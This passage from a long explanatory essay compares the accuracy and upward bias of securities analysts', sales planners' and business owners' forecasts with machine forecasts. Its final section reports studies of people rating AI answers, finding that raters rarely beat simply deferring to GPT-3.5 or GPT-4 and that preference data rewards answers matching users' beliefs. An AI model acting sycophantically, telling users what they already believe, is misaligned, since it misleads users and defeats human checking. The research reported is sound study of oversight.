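Analysts' earnings forecasts for one year ahead were more accurate than those of every model that did not use them as an input. Their forecasts for two years ahead were less accurate than those of all these models, and also less accurate than assuming that earnings would not change.

De Silva and Thesmar then split the difference in accuracy into information advantage, bias and noise. These are the averages across the seven methods in their 2021 working paper. (They divided earnings by share price before this step, so the figures do not add up exactly to the gaps in the table above.)

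| Component | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information advantage | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Bias | 2.4 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| Noise | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

In one-year forecasts, the analysts' information advantage was larger than their bias and noise combined, but in two-year forecasts, bias alone was more than twice the information advantage. Only larger, older and more profitable companies tend to have three-year forecasts, but bias and noise also grew with the forecast horizon among companies that had forecasts at all three horizons.

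The first row of this table needs a correction. De Silva and Thesmar concluded in their working paper that the information advantage stays constant as the horizon lengthens, but in the version they published in 2024, they report that it decays rapidly. In both versions, they found that bias and noise rise strongly. The published finding should be used, and it is more plausible, since a manager's hint about this quarter's orders is unlikely to reveal much about earnings three years away. It also changes the explanation for the analysts' poor long-range record. The explanation in the working paper was that bias and noise outweighed information that was still valuable, whereas the published version shows that analysts also have less useful information to contribute.

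In the 2021 version, combining the analysts' forecasts with the machine's reduced MSE by about 10% at one year and about 33% at longer horizons, compared with the analysts alone. Most of the long-range gain came from the machine. In a comparison of the best machine in each row of the first table, access to the analysts' forecasts reduced the machine's MSE by 38% at one year, 8% at two and 3% at three. Either less information or more noise in the analysts' longer-range forecasts could explain this decline, because noise makes it harder for the machine to extract what the analysts know.

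De Silva and Thesmar take no position on what causes the bias. They can reproduce its growth without assuming a conflict of interest, using a model in which forecasters rely on a rough default when the future is hard to predict, and the default gives too much weight to current earnings. But the model explains the size of the errors better than their direction, because forecasters who gave too much weight to current earnings would usually forecast too low when earnings were growing.

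### How far the forecasts lean upward

The bias figures in the table above are averages of squares, so they don't show the direction of the bias. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) reports the direction, comparing US analysts' forecasts with actual earnings from 1986 to 2019, with about a million or more observations at each forecast horizon. The final column below shows how far forecasts exceeded actual earnings, as a percentage of those earnings.

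| What analysts forecast | Average forecast | Average actual | Overshoot | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings one quarter ahead | $0.319 | $0.291 | $0.028 | 10% |
| Earnings two quarters ahead | $0.376 | $0.323 | $0.053 | 16% |
| Earnings three quarters ahead | $0.413 | $0.341 | $0.072 | 21% |
| Annual earnings, one year ahead | $1.320 | $1.167 | $0.154 | 13% |
| Annual earnings, two years ahead | $1.771 | $1.387 | $0.384 | 28% |

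Forecasts were too high on average at every horizon, and chance is a poor explanation for any of these overshoots. The lean grew with distance for both quarterly and annual earnings. (Quarterly and annual percentages are not directly comparable, because they describe profits over different lengths of time.)

This upward bias accounts for very little of the analysts' error on a single company. At one year, the squared bias is about 0.024, or 3.5% of their MSE of 0.686. At two years, the share is about 7%. The bias matters more in an average across companies. If errors were independent, squared bias would make up half the MSE of an average over about 28 companies at one year and about 13 at two years. But analysts' errors are often correlated. Their optimism spiked during the internet bubble and again in the financial crisis, so averaging across companies would leave more variance than this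 calculation assumes.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues also built a machine forecast whose average error was indistinguishable from zero at every horizon. It was slightly more accurate than analysts even at one year, with an MSE of 0.670 against 0.686. De Silva and Thesmar found that analysts were more accurate at that horizon, but the two findings are compatible because this machine forecast used the analysts' forecasts among its most important inputs and largely corrected them.

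Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that investors could profit by trading against the errors their machine-learning model predicted. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute this profit to look-ahead bias, because the model used information investors did not yet have. When they removed the bias, the profit disappeared, and simpler linear models forecast earnings just as accurately. This weakens the evidence that a model can predict which companies' forecasts will be too high. It doesn't affect the average overshoots in the table, which are calculated only from analysts' forecasts and actual earnings.

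### Why a good forecaster can fail a bias test

Another objection concerns what counts as evidence of bias. Economists often compare a forecaster's revisions with her later errors. Suppose an analyst raises her earnings forecast from $10 to $12. If earnings after such revisions are usually $13, she is reacting too little to news, and if they are usually $11, she is reacting too much. In standard theory, a forecaster who fully uses her information shows neither pattern in her errors, so researchers have often taken either one as a sign of psychological bias.

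Frank, Gao and Yang (2025), in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, applied this test to machine forecasts of company earnings, which also failed. The machine forecasts nearly passed one year ahead but overreacted strongly two years ahead. Human analysts' forecasts underreacted somewhat one year ahead and nearly passed two years ahead.

Frank and colleagues' explanation involves regularization, a standard technique for preventing a model from learning chance patterns in its training data. Suppose past data suggest that an extra $1 of earnings this year predicts an extra $0.80 next year. A regularized model might use $0.60 instead. That introduces some bias, but when the data are noisy it removes enough variance to lower the MSE. The model will then revise too little when real news arrives, which looks like underreaction. Noise has the opposite effect, because a misleadingly good year raises the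 forecast, the next year disappoints, and the model appears to have overreacted. The test result depends on which effect is stronger, so a sensible forecaster can fail in either direction. When Frank and colleagues strengthened the regularization in their models, the results moved towards underreaction, as their theory predicted.

The objection undermines studies that infer a psychological failing from the revision test. In the published version of their paper, De Silva and Thesmar raise the related problem that growing noise alone can reverse the test's result at longer horizons, whether or not analysts overreact. The objection might also explain part of the bias term in their decomposition, because that term counts every predictable error, including those that come from sensible caution.

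Regularization can't explain why analysts' forecasts are too high on average. In Frank and colleagues' model, it shrinks forecasts towards the average, which lowers high forecasts and raises low ones but leaves the average error at zero. It also can't fully explain why analysts are less accurate than machines at long range. Regularization is meant to reduce mean squared error, yet the analysts' was 40% higher than the best machine's at two years and 69% higher at three.

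Frank and colleagues give a reason to think that gap may not be permanent. Their machines' forecasts had a mean squared error 7% lower than analysts' over 1986 to 2019, but the analysts were more accurate after 2013. The researchers suggest that analysts had begun using machine learning themselves, after free software made it much easier. Analysts with degrees in subjects such as statistics or computer science shifted sharply towards overreaction in those years, while others changed only modestly. The technical group included only 173 analysts, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

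### What happened when Europe changed how investors pay for research

If incentives cause some of the optimism, changing them should reduce it. The European Union provided a test in 2018. Until then, brokers commonly gave research to fund managers who traded through them, and the trading commissions covered its cost. A law known as MiFID II made fund managers pay for research separately. ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group's *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Consultation Paper Draft Technical Advice* (2025) lists reducing conflicts of interest among the law's aims. (ESMA is the EU's markets regulator, and by then it was consulting on changes to these research rules.)

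The clearest effect was on the amount of research. In *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019) found that fewer analysts covered European companies relative to American ones, and that those who remained followed fewer companies and issued fewer forecasts.

The remaining forecasts seem to have improved. In a student paper, Solonaru and Tornea (2020) compared the change among affected companies with the change elsewhere over the same period (a difference-in-differences design) and found lower bias and higher accuracy. The improvement came partly from weaker analysts dropping out and partly from the remaining analysts becoming more accurate. IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality* reports an 18% fall in forecast errors for affected companies and credits competition among analysts, whose clients had become choosier.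 Columbia Business School summarises a study by Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota that also found fewer but better forecasts.

ESMA (2020) reported that people in the industry, often citing surveys, said research quality had worsened, while surveys by public authorities gave mixed results. Direct measurements of forecast error deserve more weight than these opinions, but they don't establish why accuracy changed. Klement, summarising work by Falko Fecht and colleagues on German banks and brokers, reports that accuracy rose somewhat, but the reasons are unclear.

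Solonaru and Tornea's result is the most direct evidence on bias, and it supports the idea that payment arrangements contribute to optimism. Individual analysts' optimism may have changed less than the average did, because some of the improvement came from a change in who was forecasting. The reform also left other incentives in place, since European analysts still needed managers to talk to them and their employers could still promote optimists.

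Reducing a conflict of interest can also reduce what analysts know. *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) found that the reform eroded European analysts' advantage over machines. Ye argues that lower pay and thinner coverage weakened analysts' incentive to gather information not found in databases. This is compatible with smaller forecast errors, since analysts can become more accurate while machines improve faster.

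### Where analysts are more accurate but biased

US analysts' forecasts up to about a year ahead are more accurate on average than machine forecasts, but biased upward. Ye matched individual analysts' forecasts with machine forecasts made on the same day about the same company, all less than a year before the results. The US analysts were closer to the actual figure in roughly 85% to 90% of pairs, although machines have been catching up. De Silva and Thesmar found that analysts were also more accurate at one year, and van Binsbergen and colleagues found an upward bias at horizons up to a year. At two and three years, analysts were less accurate than machines over the decades studied, and at two years their measured optimism was also larger.

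The analysts' short-range advantage comes from information. A fixed program always gives the same forecast from the same data, so only the analysts can lose accuracy to noise in this comparison. De Silva and Thesmar estimate that one-year noise would fall from 1.8 with a single analyst to 0.4 with an unlimited number, on the scale used in the tables. Both figures are much smaller than the one-year information advantage of 5.7. The method assumes that analysts weigh their private information correctly, which is a safer assumption at one year than at longer horizons. Lower noise accounted for much of the improvement in the intelligence tournaments, but those tournaments compared groups of people, all of them noisy.

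The conditions in which analysts do best also suggest that their advantage comes from information. Across the 47 stock markets in Ye's study, analysts had a larger advantage over machines in countries with better public data and greater transparency. She attributes this to their ability to interpret context that a machine working from numerical data misses. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021), an AI predicted share returns better than most analysts overall. Analysts still did better when institutional knowledge was crucial, for instance with companies that were in financial distress or whose value lay in intangible assets such as patents and brands.

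Analysts' forecasts may not be biased upward outside countries like the United States. Ye found that analysts in markets with less transparent information consistently forecast earnings too low. Subtracting the American overshoot from those forecasts would make them less accurate.

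## What sales managers' and planners' adjustments show

Analysts build their own forecasts, but people who forecast sales inside a company usually start from a software forecast, which they accept or adjust. A researcher can compare the software forecast, the final forecast and actual sales to see how the adjustment affected accuracy and bias for each product.

### From a sales history to a final forecast

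The software often knows only the product's past sales. A common method, exponential smoothing, moves the previous forecast part of the way toward the latest sales figure:

$$\text{new forecast} = \text{old forecast} + \alpha \times (\text{latest sales} - \text{old forecast})$$

If α is 0.2 and customers bought 600 units when the forecast was 500, the new forecast is 520. A small α keeps one odd month from changing the forecast much, but it also makes the forecast slow to reflect a real change in demand. The formula has no term for a promotion planned for next month.

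People therefore make what forecasters call judgmental adjustments to the software's figures. In the four companies that Fildes and colleagues observed, staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales generally met to compare these figures with promotion plans, weather forecasts and news about customers, and then agreed on a final forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that the pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. The food manufacturer changed 91% of its software's forecasts.

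Some people at the meeting want a higher forecast than others. A sales manager loses sales if her product runs out, so she has a reason to ask for more than she expects to sell, and the reason is stronger when stock is scarce. Suppose two managers each expect to sell 100 units, but the factory can make only 120 and divides them in proportion to the forecasts. If both forecast 100, each gets 60. If one forecasts 150 instead, she gets 72 and her colleague gets 48. If the factory could fill both requests, forecasting 150 would just leave her with 50 units she doesn't expect to sell.

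Pressure can also bias forecasts downward. Fildes and colleagues cite a US survey in which 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, perhaps because a low forecast is easy to beat. So nobody should assume the direction of the bias before measuring it.

### The original finding, from one company

For about two decades, almost all the evidence on adjustments to individual product forecasts came from four studies of a single company. In the first, *Managerial intervention in forecasting* (1986), Mathews and Diamantopoulos compared a smoothing model's forecasts with managers' revisions for 281 products. The revised forecasts had smaller and less variable errors, and managers improved more forecasts than they made worse. The study also found "some indication" that revision increased the overall bias. Their six-quarter follow-up, *Judgemental revision of sales forecasts* (1989), generally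 supported revision as a way to improve accuracy, although its effectiveness varied.

According to Fildes and colleagues, the four studies from 1986 to 1992 show that revision tends to improve accuracy, sometimes only marginally, and to introduce bias. People now make this claim about sales managers in general, but it was originally a cautious statement about one firm.

### Four companies and 66,000 forecasts

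Fildes and colleagues collected about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. For each one, they had the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. They circulated the results in 2006 and published a later version in 2009. The manufacturers made medicines, food and household cleaning products, and forecast monthly. The retailer forecast weekly and changed far fewer of its forecasts. People had changed nearly 13,000 forecasts across the four companies.

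The table gives the size of the error as a percentage of actual sales, ignoring its direction. The means leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

| Forecasts that people changed | Mean error, software | Mean error, final | Median error, software | Median error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
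| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Adjustments cut the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points, to 33.6%, when the two rows are weighted by the number of forecasts in each. This matches the average gain that Fildes and Goodwin report for the three companies. The whole gain came from forecasts that people lowered. When people raised a forecast, the median error fell a little but the mean error rose by more than ten points, which means that the typical increase helped slightly while a minority made the error much larger. Squaring the errors would give that minority even more weight.

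Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, adjustment would have reduced the mean error by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. The 20-point figure seems to be the gain on the lowered forecasts alone (46.9% to 26.6%). Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the gain is about 9 points, which is still more than twice the actual 3.6.

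The direction of the errors is clearest from the medians:

| Forecasts that people changed | Software's median error | Final median error |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 9.8% too low | 9.4% too high |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 14.0% too high | 2.2% too low |
| Retailer, raised | 0.0% | 39.2% too high |
| Retailer, lowered | 22.3% too high | 3.6% too low |

(Medians are safer than means here because percentage errors are lopsided. A forecast of 300 units for a product that sells 100 is 200% too high, but no forecast can be more than 100% too low. The same lopsidedness makes the mean errors in the first table somewhat unfair to people who raise forecasts.)

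The manufacturers' staff were good at spotting which of the software's forecasts needed raising, since those forecasts were typically about 10% too low. But they raised them roughly twice as much as they should have.

### Is the overshoot optimism?

An overshoot on raised forecasts isn't enough to show optimism. A planner who has no preference for high numbers but overreacts to all news will make her raised forecasts too high and her lowered forecasts too low. Pure guesswork would produce the same pattern. Anyone who sorts forecasts by the direction of the adjustment will find some overshoot on each side.

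The manufacturers' adjustments overshot more when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, which suggests a directional bias. The typical upward change was about 20% and left the forecast 9.4% too high, an overshoot of nearly half the change. The typical downward change was about 14% and left the forecast 2.2% too low, an overshoot of about a sixth. Equally strong overreaction in both directions would not produce that gap.

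The staff also chose the wrong direction more often when they raised forecasts (34% of the time) than when they lowered them (28%). Fildes and colleagues checked whether these mistakes happened only because the promised sales arrived a month late. If so, the next month's adjustments should have been better than usual. But of the upward changes that manufacturers made just after a wrong-direction adjustment, 43% were also in the wrong direction.

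Overall, though, the manufacturers' adjustments added only a little bias. Where people changed the software's forecasts, those forecasts had been about 14% too high on average, and the final ones were about 18% too high. These figures are weighted averages of the means, and percentage errors are lopsided, which exaggerates both. The staff removed most of the software's over-forecasting on some products but introduced over-forecasting on others.

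The software's errors also weaken the case that people contributed knowledge. None of the companies had tuned its forecasting method properly. For products whose forecasts manufacturers' staff lowered, repeating last month's sales would have had a mean error of about 41%, compared with the software's 47%. The adjusted forecasts had a mean error of 27%, so the staff did more than make up for a poor formula. But part of their gain came from correcting errors that better software would have avoided.

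### When a forecast is really a stock order

Half of the retailer's upward changes were in the wrong direction, and raising forecasts doubled their mean error. Fildes and Goodwin found out why by talking to the forecasters, who were often estimating the stock needed to avoid running out rather than likely sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 as the forecast to be safe.

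Those numbers are biased as predictions of sales but might have been sensible as stock orders, although the retailer had never worked out how much protection against running out was worth paying for. Other managers could also mistake the figures for predictions and add their own safety margin.

Telling people to keep their forecasts separate from stock targets may not be enough. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which people who knew the company's target for keeping products in stock let it influence their forecasts, even though they were told to forecast the most likely demand and were paid more for smaller errors. In a new experiment with 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, a high target raised forecasts more when the product was on promotion. The researchers had expected people to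 be more careful with perishable goods, which go to waste if unsold, but found no convincing evidence of this.

These participants had no sales bonus at stake and no product of their own to be enthusiastic about, so a directional bias can come from confusing an estimate with a precaution.

### Six datasets pooled

The four companies might have been unusual. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, gathered about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products, and reduced bias for only just over half. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse. Downward adjustments typically helped, especially large ones.

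"Just over half" counts products without regard to how much each one gained or lost, so adjustments could still improve accuracy on average. If people cut the error by 10 units on 52 of 100 products and raised it by 2 units on the other 48, the average error would fall by more than 4 units. The figure is still too low for adjustment to be helping almost everywhere.

It also hides large differences between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues cite an earlier version of the analysis, in which adjustments reduced bias in 37.5% to 77.5% of cases and improved accuracy in 16.5% to 84.4%. These appear to be shares of products. A company at the bottom of that range would do better to use the software's forecasts unadjusted.

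In a typical dataset, people's adjustments reduced bias on more than half of products, which counts against the claim that people add it. Software forecasts can be biased too, particularly when demand is changing and the formula is slow to follow, and a person who corrects for this may make the forecast less biased.

In their pooled analysis, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information that the software lacked. Forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little. Fildes and Goodwin had seen this in meetings, where managers closely examined the latest movements in a sales graph and often ignored older data. People can invent a reason for almost any movement, including a random one. In a laboratory experiment that Fildes and colleagues cite, participants kept making adjustments even while a display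 showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

Securities analysts had a measurable information advantage over machines at short horizons. Sales planners might be expected to have a larger one, since they can ask the marketing department what it is planning. They may know something useful despite the weak result. A planner who knows about a promotion but predicts twice its likely effect can be hard to tell from an uninformed one by accuracy alone.

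More recent evidence suggests that planners adjust forecasts down as well as up. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) uses about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Managers lowered forecasts that were running too high and raised those that were running too low. They reacted more strongly to errors when the forecasts came from AI, and made smaller changes as the system improved. These findings are consistent with managers trying to correct bias, but they don't establish how much bias remained afterwards.

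### Making sales managers show their sources

Brüggen, Grabner and Sedatole found unusually good evidence on whether sales managers who inflate forecasts believe the inflated figures. For *The Folly of Forecasting* (2021), which they also describe in SF Magazine, they studied a multinational maker of agricultural chemicals, whose sales depended on weather, pests and crop prices. Many of its products shared a few active ingredients that took a long time to obtain. Some ingredients were so scarce that planners had to divide them between products, much as in the example of the two managers and the 120 units.

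Sales managers had been giving the factory one number per product. The company then introduced a system that made them divide it into two parts:

- expected sales from fairly predictable sources, such as repeat customers
- a separate estimate for each source of demand that depended on an outside event, such as a change in the weather or a competitor's move, with the event's probability, its timing, and the direction and size of its effect

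The official forecast included events that a manager judged 90% likely. Events judged between 60% and 90% likely stayed out of production plans, but production managers could see them in the system. A manager who wanted a high forecast now had to tie it to a particular event and state that event's probability where the people who would act on the forecast could see it.

The researchers compared forecasts, stock levels and production changes before and after the switch. Forecast errors became smaller. Stocks of finished goods also fell for products that were harder to forecast because their markets were uncertain or their production was complex. Stocks of half-finished goods rose because the factory could now put off final manufacturing and packaging until it knew more. Putting off these steps didn't lead to an increase in costly last-minute changes to production plans.

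Upward bias also fell, except for products that were short of production resources. On those, the researchers found no decline.

The exception helps distinguish optimism from self-interest because they predict different results. An optimistic manager overestimates demand because she pictures good outcomes and neglects bad ones. Making her list events and estimate their probabilities should help whether or not the ingredients are scarce, since scarcity doesn't change what customers want. A manager who exaggerates to get a bigger share still has a reason to do so after this exercise, and that reason is strongest for the products where the bias persisted. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* also identifies scarce products as the ones whose forecasts managers most want to inflate.

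This evidence isn't proof, because it comes from one company that changed its system once, and the researchers say only that strong incentives "could be" the reason. Scarce products may have differed in other ways. Measurement could also contribute. If a company counts what it sold rather than what customers tried to buy, an honest forecast of 100 will look too high whenever only 60 units were available. But that would better explain why forecasts for scarce products always look inflated than why the new system failed to reduce the inflation.

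Optimism is still relevant despite the exception. For products in good supply, bias fell after the change, which may have happened because people thought more clearly or because they were uncomfortable being watched.

### What rewards and training changed

A much larger experiment tested incentives directly, although its subjects weren't adjusting a computer's forecast. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, surveyed 6,594 US firms in ten rounds between 2019 and 2024. Nearly all the respondents were founders or chief executives, and most of the firms were tiny. Respondents predicted the revenue their firms would receive through a particular payments company over the next three months. The company took part in the study, so the researchers could check every forecast against its records.

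The forecasts were 16% too high on average, and only 18% of them came within 10% of the actual figure. Owners differed widely. Among firms that answered at least eight times, the firm at the tenth percentile was typically 37% too low and the firm at the ninetieth percentile was 51% too high.

In three of the rounds, the researchers randomly varied the reward for coming within 10%, from nothing to $400. The largest reward cut average optimism by about three quarters. Owners apparently could give a less rosy forecast when they had enough reason to, which suggests that some of their optimism was a choice or a habit that served them, perhaps by keeping up their own spirits or those of their employees and investors. The effect didn't last into later rounds. (Average optimism also happened to be low in those three rounds, between 4% and 8%, so there was less of it to remove.)

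Accuracy barely improved. Each extra $100 raised the share of forecasts within 10% by only 0.9 percentage points. The gain was small because mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, and the bias term was small. On the scale that Bloom and colleagues use, the average error across the whole survey was 0.163 and the mean squared error was 0.812. The square of the average error is 0.027, about 3% of the mean squared error. Removing all the shared optimism would therefore have left about 97% of the squared error, most of it from differences between firms and from unpredictability.

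Training, which consisted of up to ten practice forecasts for an imaginary business, had no measurable effect on bias or accuracy. Asking owners to think through good and bad scenarios before forecasting had no effect either. A dashboard of the firm's own recent revenue raised the share of accurate forecasts by about two percentage points and reduced bias, but only while the owner was looking at it.

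These results are consistent with those from the chemical company. People who bias their forecasts upward because they benefit from it are unlikely to stop after forecasting training, but they may stop if the incentive changes. The comparison is loose, because a shop owner predicting her own takings isn't competing with a colleague for a scarce ingredient.

### When overrides raise profit

The most accurate demand forecast isn't always the most profitable. Suppose a spare part earns $9 if it sells and loses $1 if it doesn't. The most profitable policy is to stock enough to meet demand 90% of the time, and that amount is well above the most likely level of sales. If the company stocks the forecast amount, a manager who forecasts high for this part increases profit even though the forecast becomes less accurate.

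*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. An algorithm set stock levels from its own demand forecasts, but for some products the chain's merchants could override the forecasts first. Overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and splits the effect on accuracy in a way that bears directly on bias. If the algorithm's error is $\varepsilon$ and the merchant changes the forecast by $\eta$, then

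$$\text{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \text{var}(\varepsilon) + \text{var}(\eta) + 2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

The merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and would have made the forecasts worse if they had been random. But the changes had a covariance of −2,065 with the algorithm's errors, because merchants tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. The error variance therefore changed by 2,361 minus twice 2,065, a fall of about 1,770. If the merchants gave their extra information the right weight, as de Silva and Thesmar assumed analysts do, their information advantage was 2,065 and the noise they added was only 296.

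The average change was 0.32 on the same scale, and its square is about 0.1. These merchants made the forecasts more accurate while shifting them almost not at all on average, so greater accuracy doesn't have to come with directional bias.

The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about two thirds of the net profit gain from overrides, while overrides clearly reduced profit in two of the lower-margin tenths. Accuracy improved most for products whose sales were growing, where past sales are a poor guide, and hardly changed for established products. Overrides raised profit more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, but Kesavan and colleagues couldn't detect a gain in accuracy for either group.

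An earlier experiment at a car parts retailer had the opposite result. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. These merchants also did well with growing products, but they lost money on mature and declining ones. One difference is that the 2025 merchants changed only the demand forecast and let the algorithm calculate the stock, which could have stopped them from adding their own safety margin to the algorithm's. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the two arrangements side by side.

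### How often managers are both more accurate and biased

The best-supported finding is that people improve accuracy more when they lower a forecast than when they raise it. This holds for the manufacturers and the retailer in the 2006 data, and for the six datasets pooled in 2025. The two collections aren't wholly independent, since the same researchers worked on both, but the difference is large and consistent.

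The stronger claim, that managers improve average accuracy while adding an upward bias, holds for some companies. It holds for the firm that Mathews and Diamantopoulos studied and, more weakly, for the three manufacturers, whose staff reduced the average error by about a tenth and added a few points to an existing bias. It doesn't hold for the retailer, where adjustments made forecasts less accurate overall, or for the spare-parts merchants, who gained accuracy without a noticeable bias in either direction. Across the pooled datasets, adjustments reduced bias on slightly more products than they increased it.

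Where an upward bias appears, its causes differ. The chemical company's managers probably wanted a larger share of scarce ingredients, while the retailer's forecasters were guarding against empty shelves. Some small-business owners became more realistic when a good forecast could earn them $400. A company that knows only that its forecasts run 10% high can't tell which cause applies, and training that might help a confused forecaster wouldn't help with one who is bargaining for stock.

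## Whether raters of AI answers show the same pattern

Securities analysts forecasting up to a year ahead were more accurate than a machine, but their errors tended to go in one direction, and enough analysts shared this bias that averaging their forecasts didn't remove it. Raters of AI answers would show the same pattern only if all three things were true of them.

### Whether raters beat the model they check

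Instead of checking a capable model's answers, a person could accept them all with no effort. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that compared people with this baseline.

For the first study, the researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers warned them that the assistant was usually but not always right, and had picked the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

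Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, a little better than guessing. After talking to the assistant, they were right 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer the assistant gave, and the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, too close to 75% to count as worse, while the others scored 69%. The arguments seemed to help on questions the model got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance and found no clear benefit overall.

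The second study gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI. One group also received a GPT-4-written list of things to look up. That group scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone again scored 75%. The list may have failed because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would help a non-expert. Ten more people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%.

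An earlier experiment had been more hopeful. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a model outscored both the model and unaided people, on factual questions and on reading comprehension. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations. On the factual questions, people who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages and people who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 against 5.8. Cross-examining the model therefore doesn't seem to have produced the gain. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. (Longer conversations might just be a sign of harder questions, and the reading questions showed no such pattern.)

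If that explanation is right, the people in the 2022 experiment knew some facts that the model lacked, an information advantage like the analysts'. Such an advantage shrinks as models improve. The models in Recchia and colleagues' studies date from 2023, and a rater checking a 2026 model must beat a much higher score.

Raters are far better than no check at all. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included answers that a model had written for a different question, and raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But in the two studies that used deference as the baseline, human judgment didn't improve average accuracy.

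### Which way the errors lean

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study made mistakes in both directions, according to the published counts. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model answered wrongly, and 120 of them failed to reject its answer. On the 576 questions that the model answered correctly, participants failed to accept its answer about 100 times. Accepting every answer would have produced 192 mistakes, all of them false acceptances.

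If each false acceptance scores +1 and each false rejection −1, as with Dana's mistakes, the rule of accepting everything has a bias of +0.25, while the participants' bias was about +0.02. The participants were less biased than the rule but also less accurate, the reverse of the analysts' pattern.

But the near-zero figure depends on how often the model was right. Participants accepted about 63% of its wrong answers and rejected about 18% of its right ones. At these rates, their bias would have been about +0.22 if the model had been right on only half the questions. The rates would probably have changed, though, because the instructions would have had to describe a less reliable assistant.

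Accepting most answers from a model that is usually right isn't a fault in itself. A participant who finds no evidence about a question does best to accept the model's answer. Similarly, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is too high on every dry day, but the forecaster has made no mistake she could have corrected.

Participants in the second study may have misread the evidence, which would be a fault. After their online research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Sound research should usually lower confidence in a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Another possibility is that GPT-4 failed on questions where online sources also mislead people. The ten people who never saw its answers were no more accurate on average, so the study doesn't show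 that seeing an answer first made people less accurate.

These studies measured a lean toward the model. The older worry is a lean toward the user, and the best-known evidence for it comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset made by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 mark how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 traits, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

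$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\varphi_1 + \alpha_2\varphi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\varphi_{23})}}$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of trait $i$, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters favoured the trait. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each answer's score built from its traits. Because truthfulness has its own weight, the weight on matching the user's beliefs measures how much raters favoured such answers when GPT-4 judged both answers equally truthful.

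Raters favoured both truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. The effects were modest, with no trait changing an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, compared with 1.3 points for agreement in the invented example of Dana's pool.

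The result depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them are more often true. If GPT-4 missed some falsehoods that raters noticed, the formula would have counted some of the raters' preference for truth as a preference for agreement.

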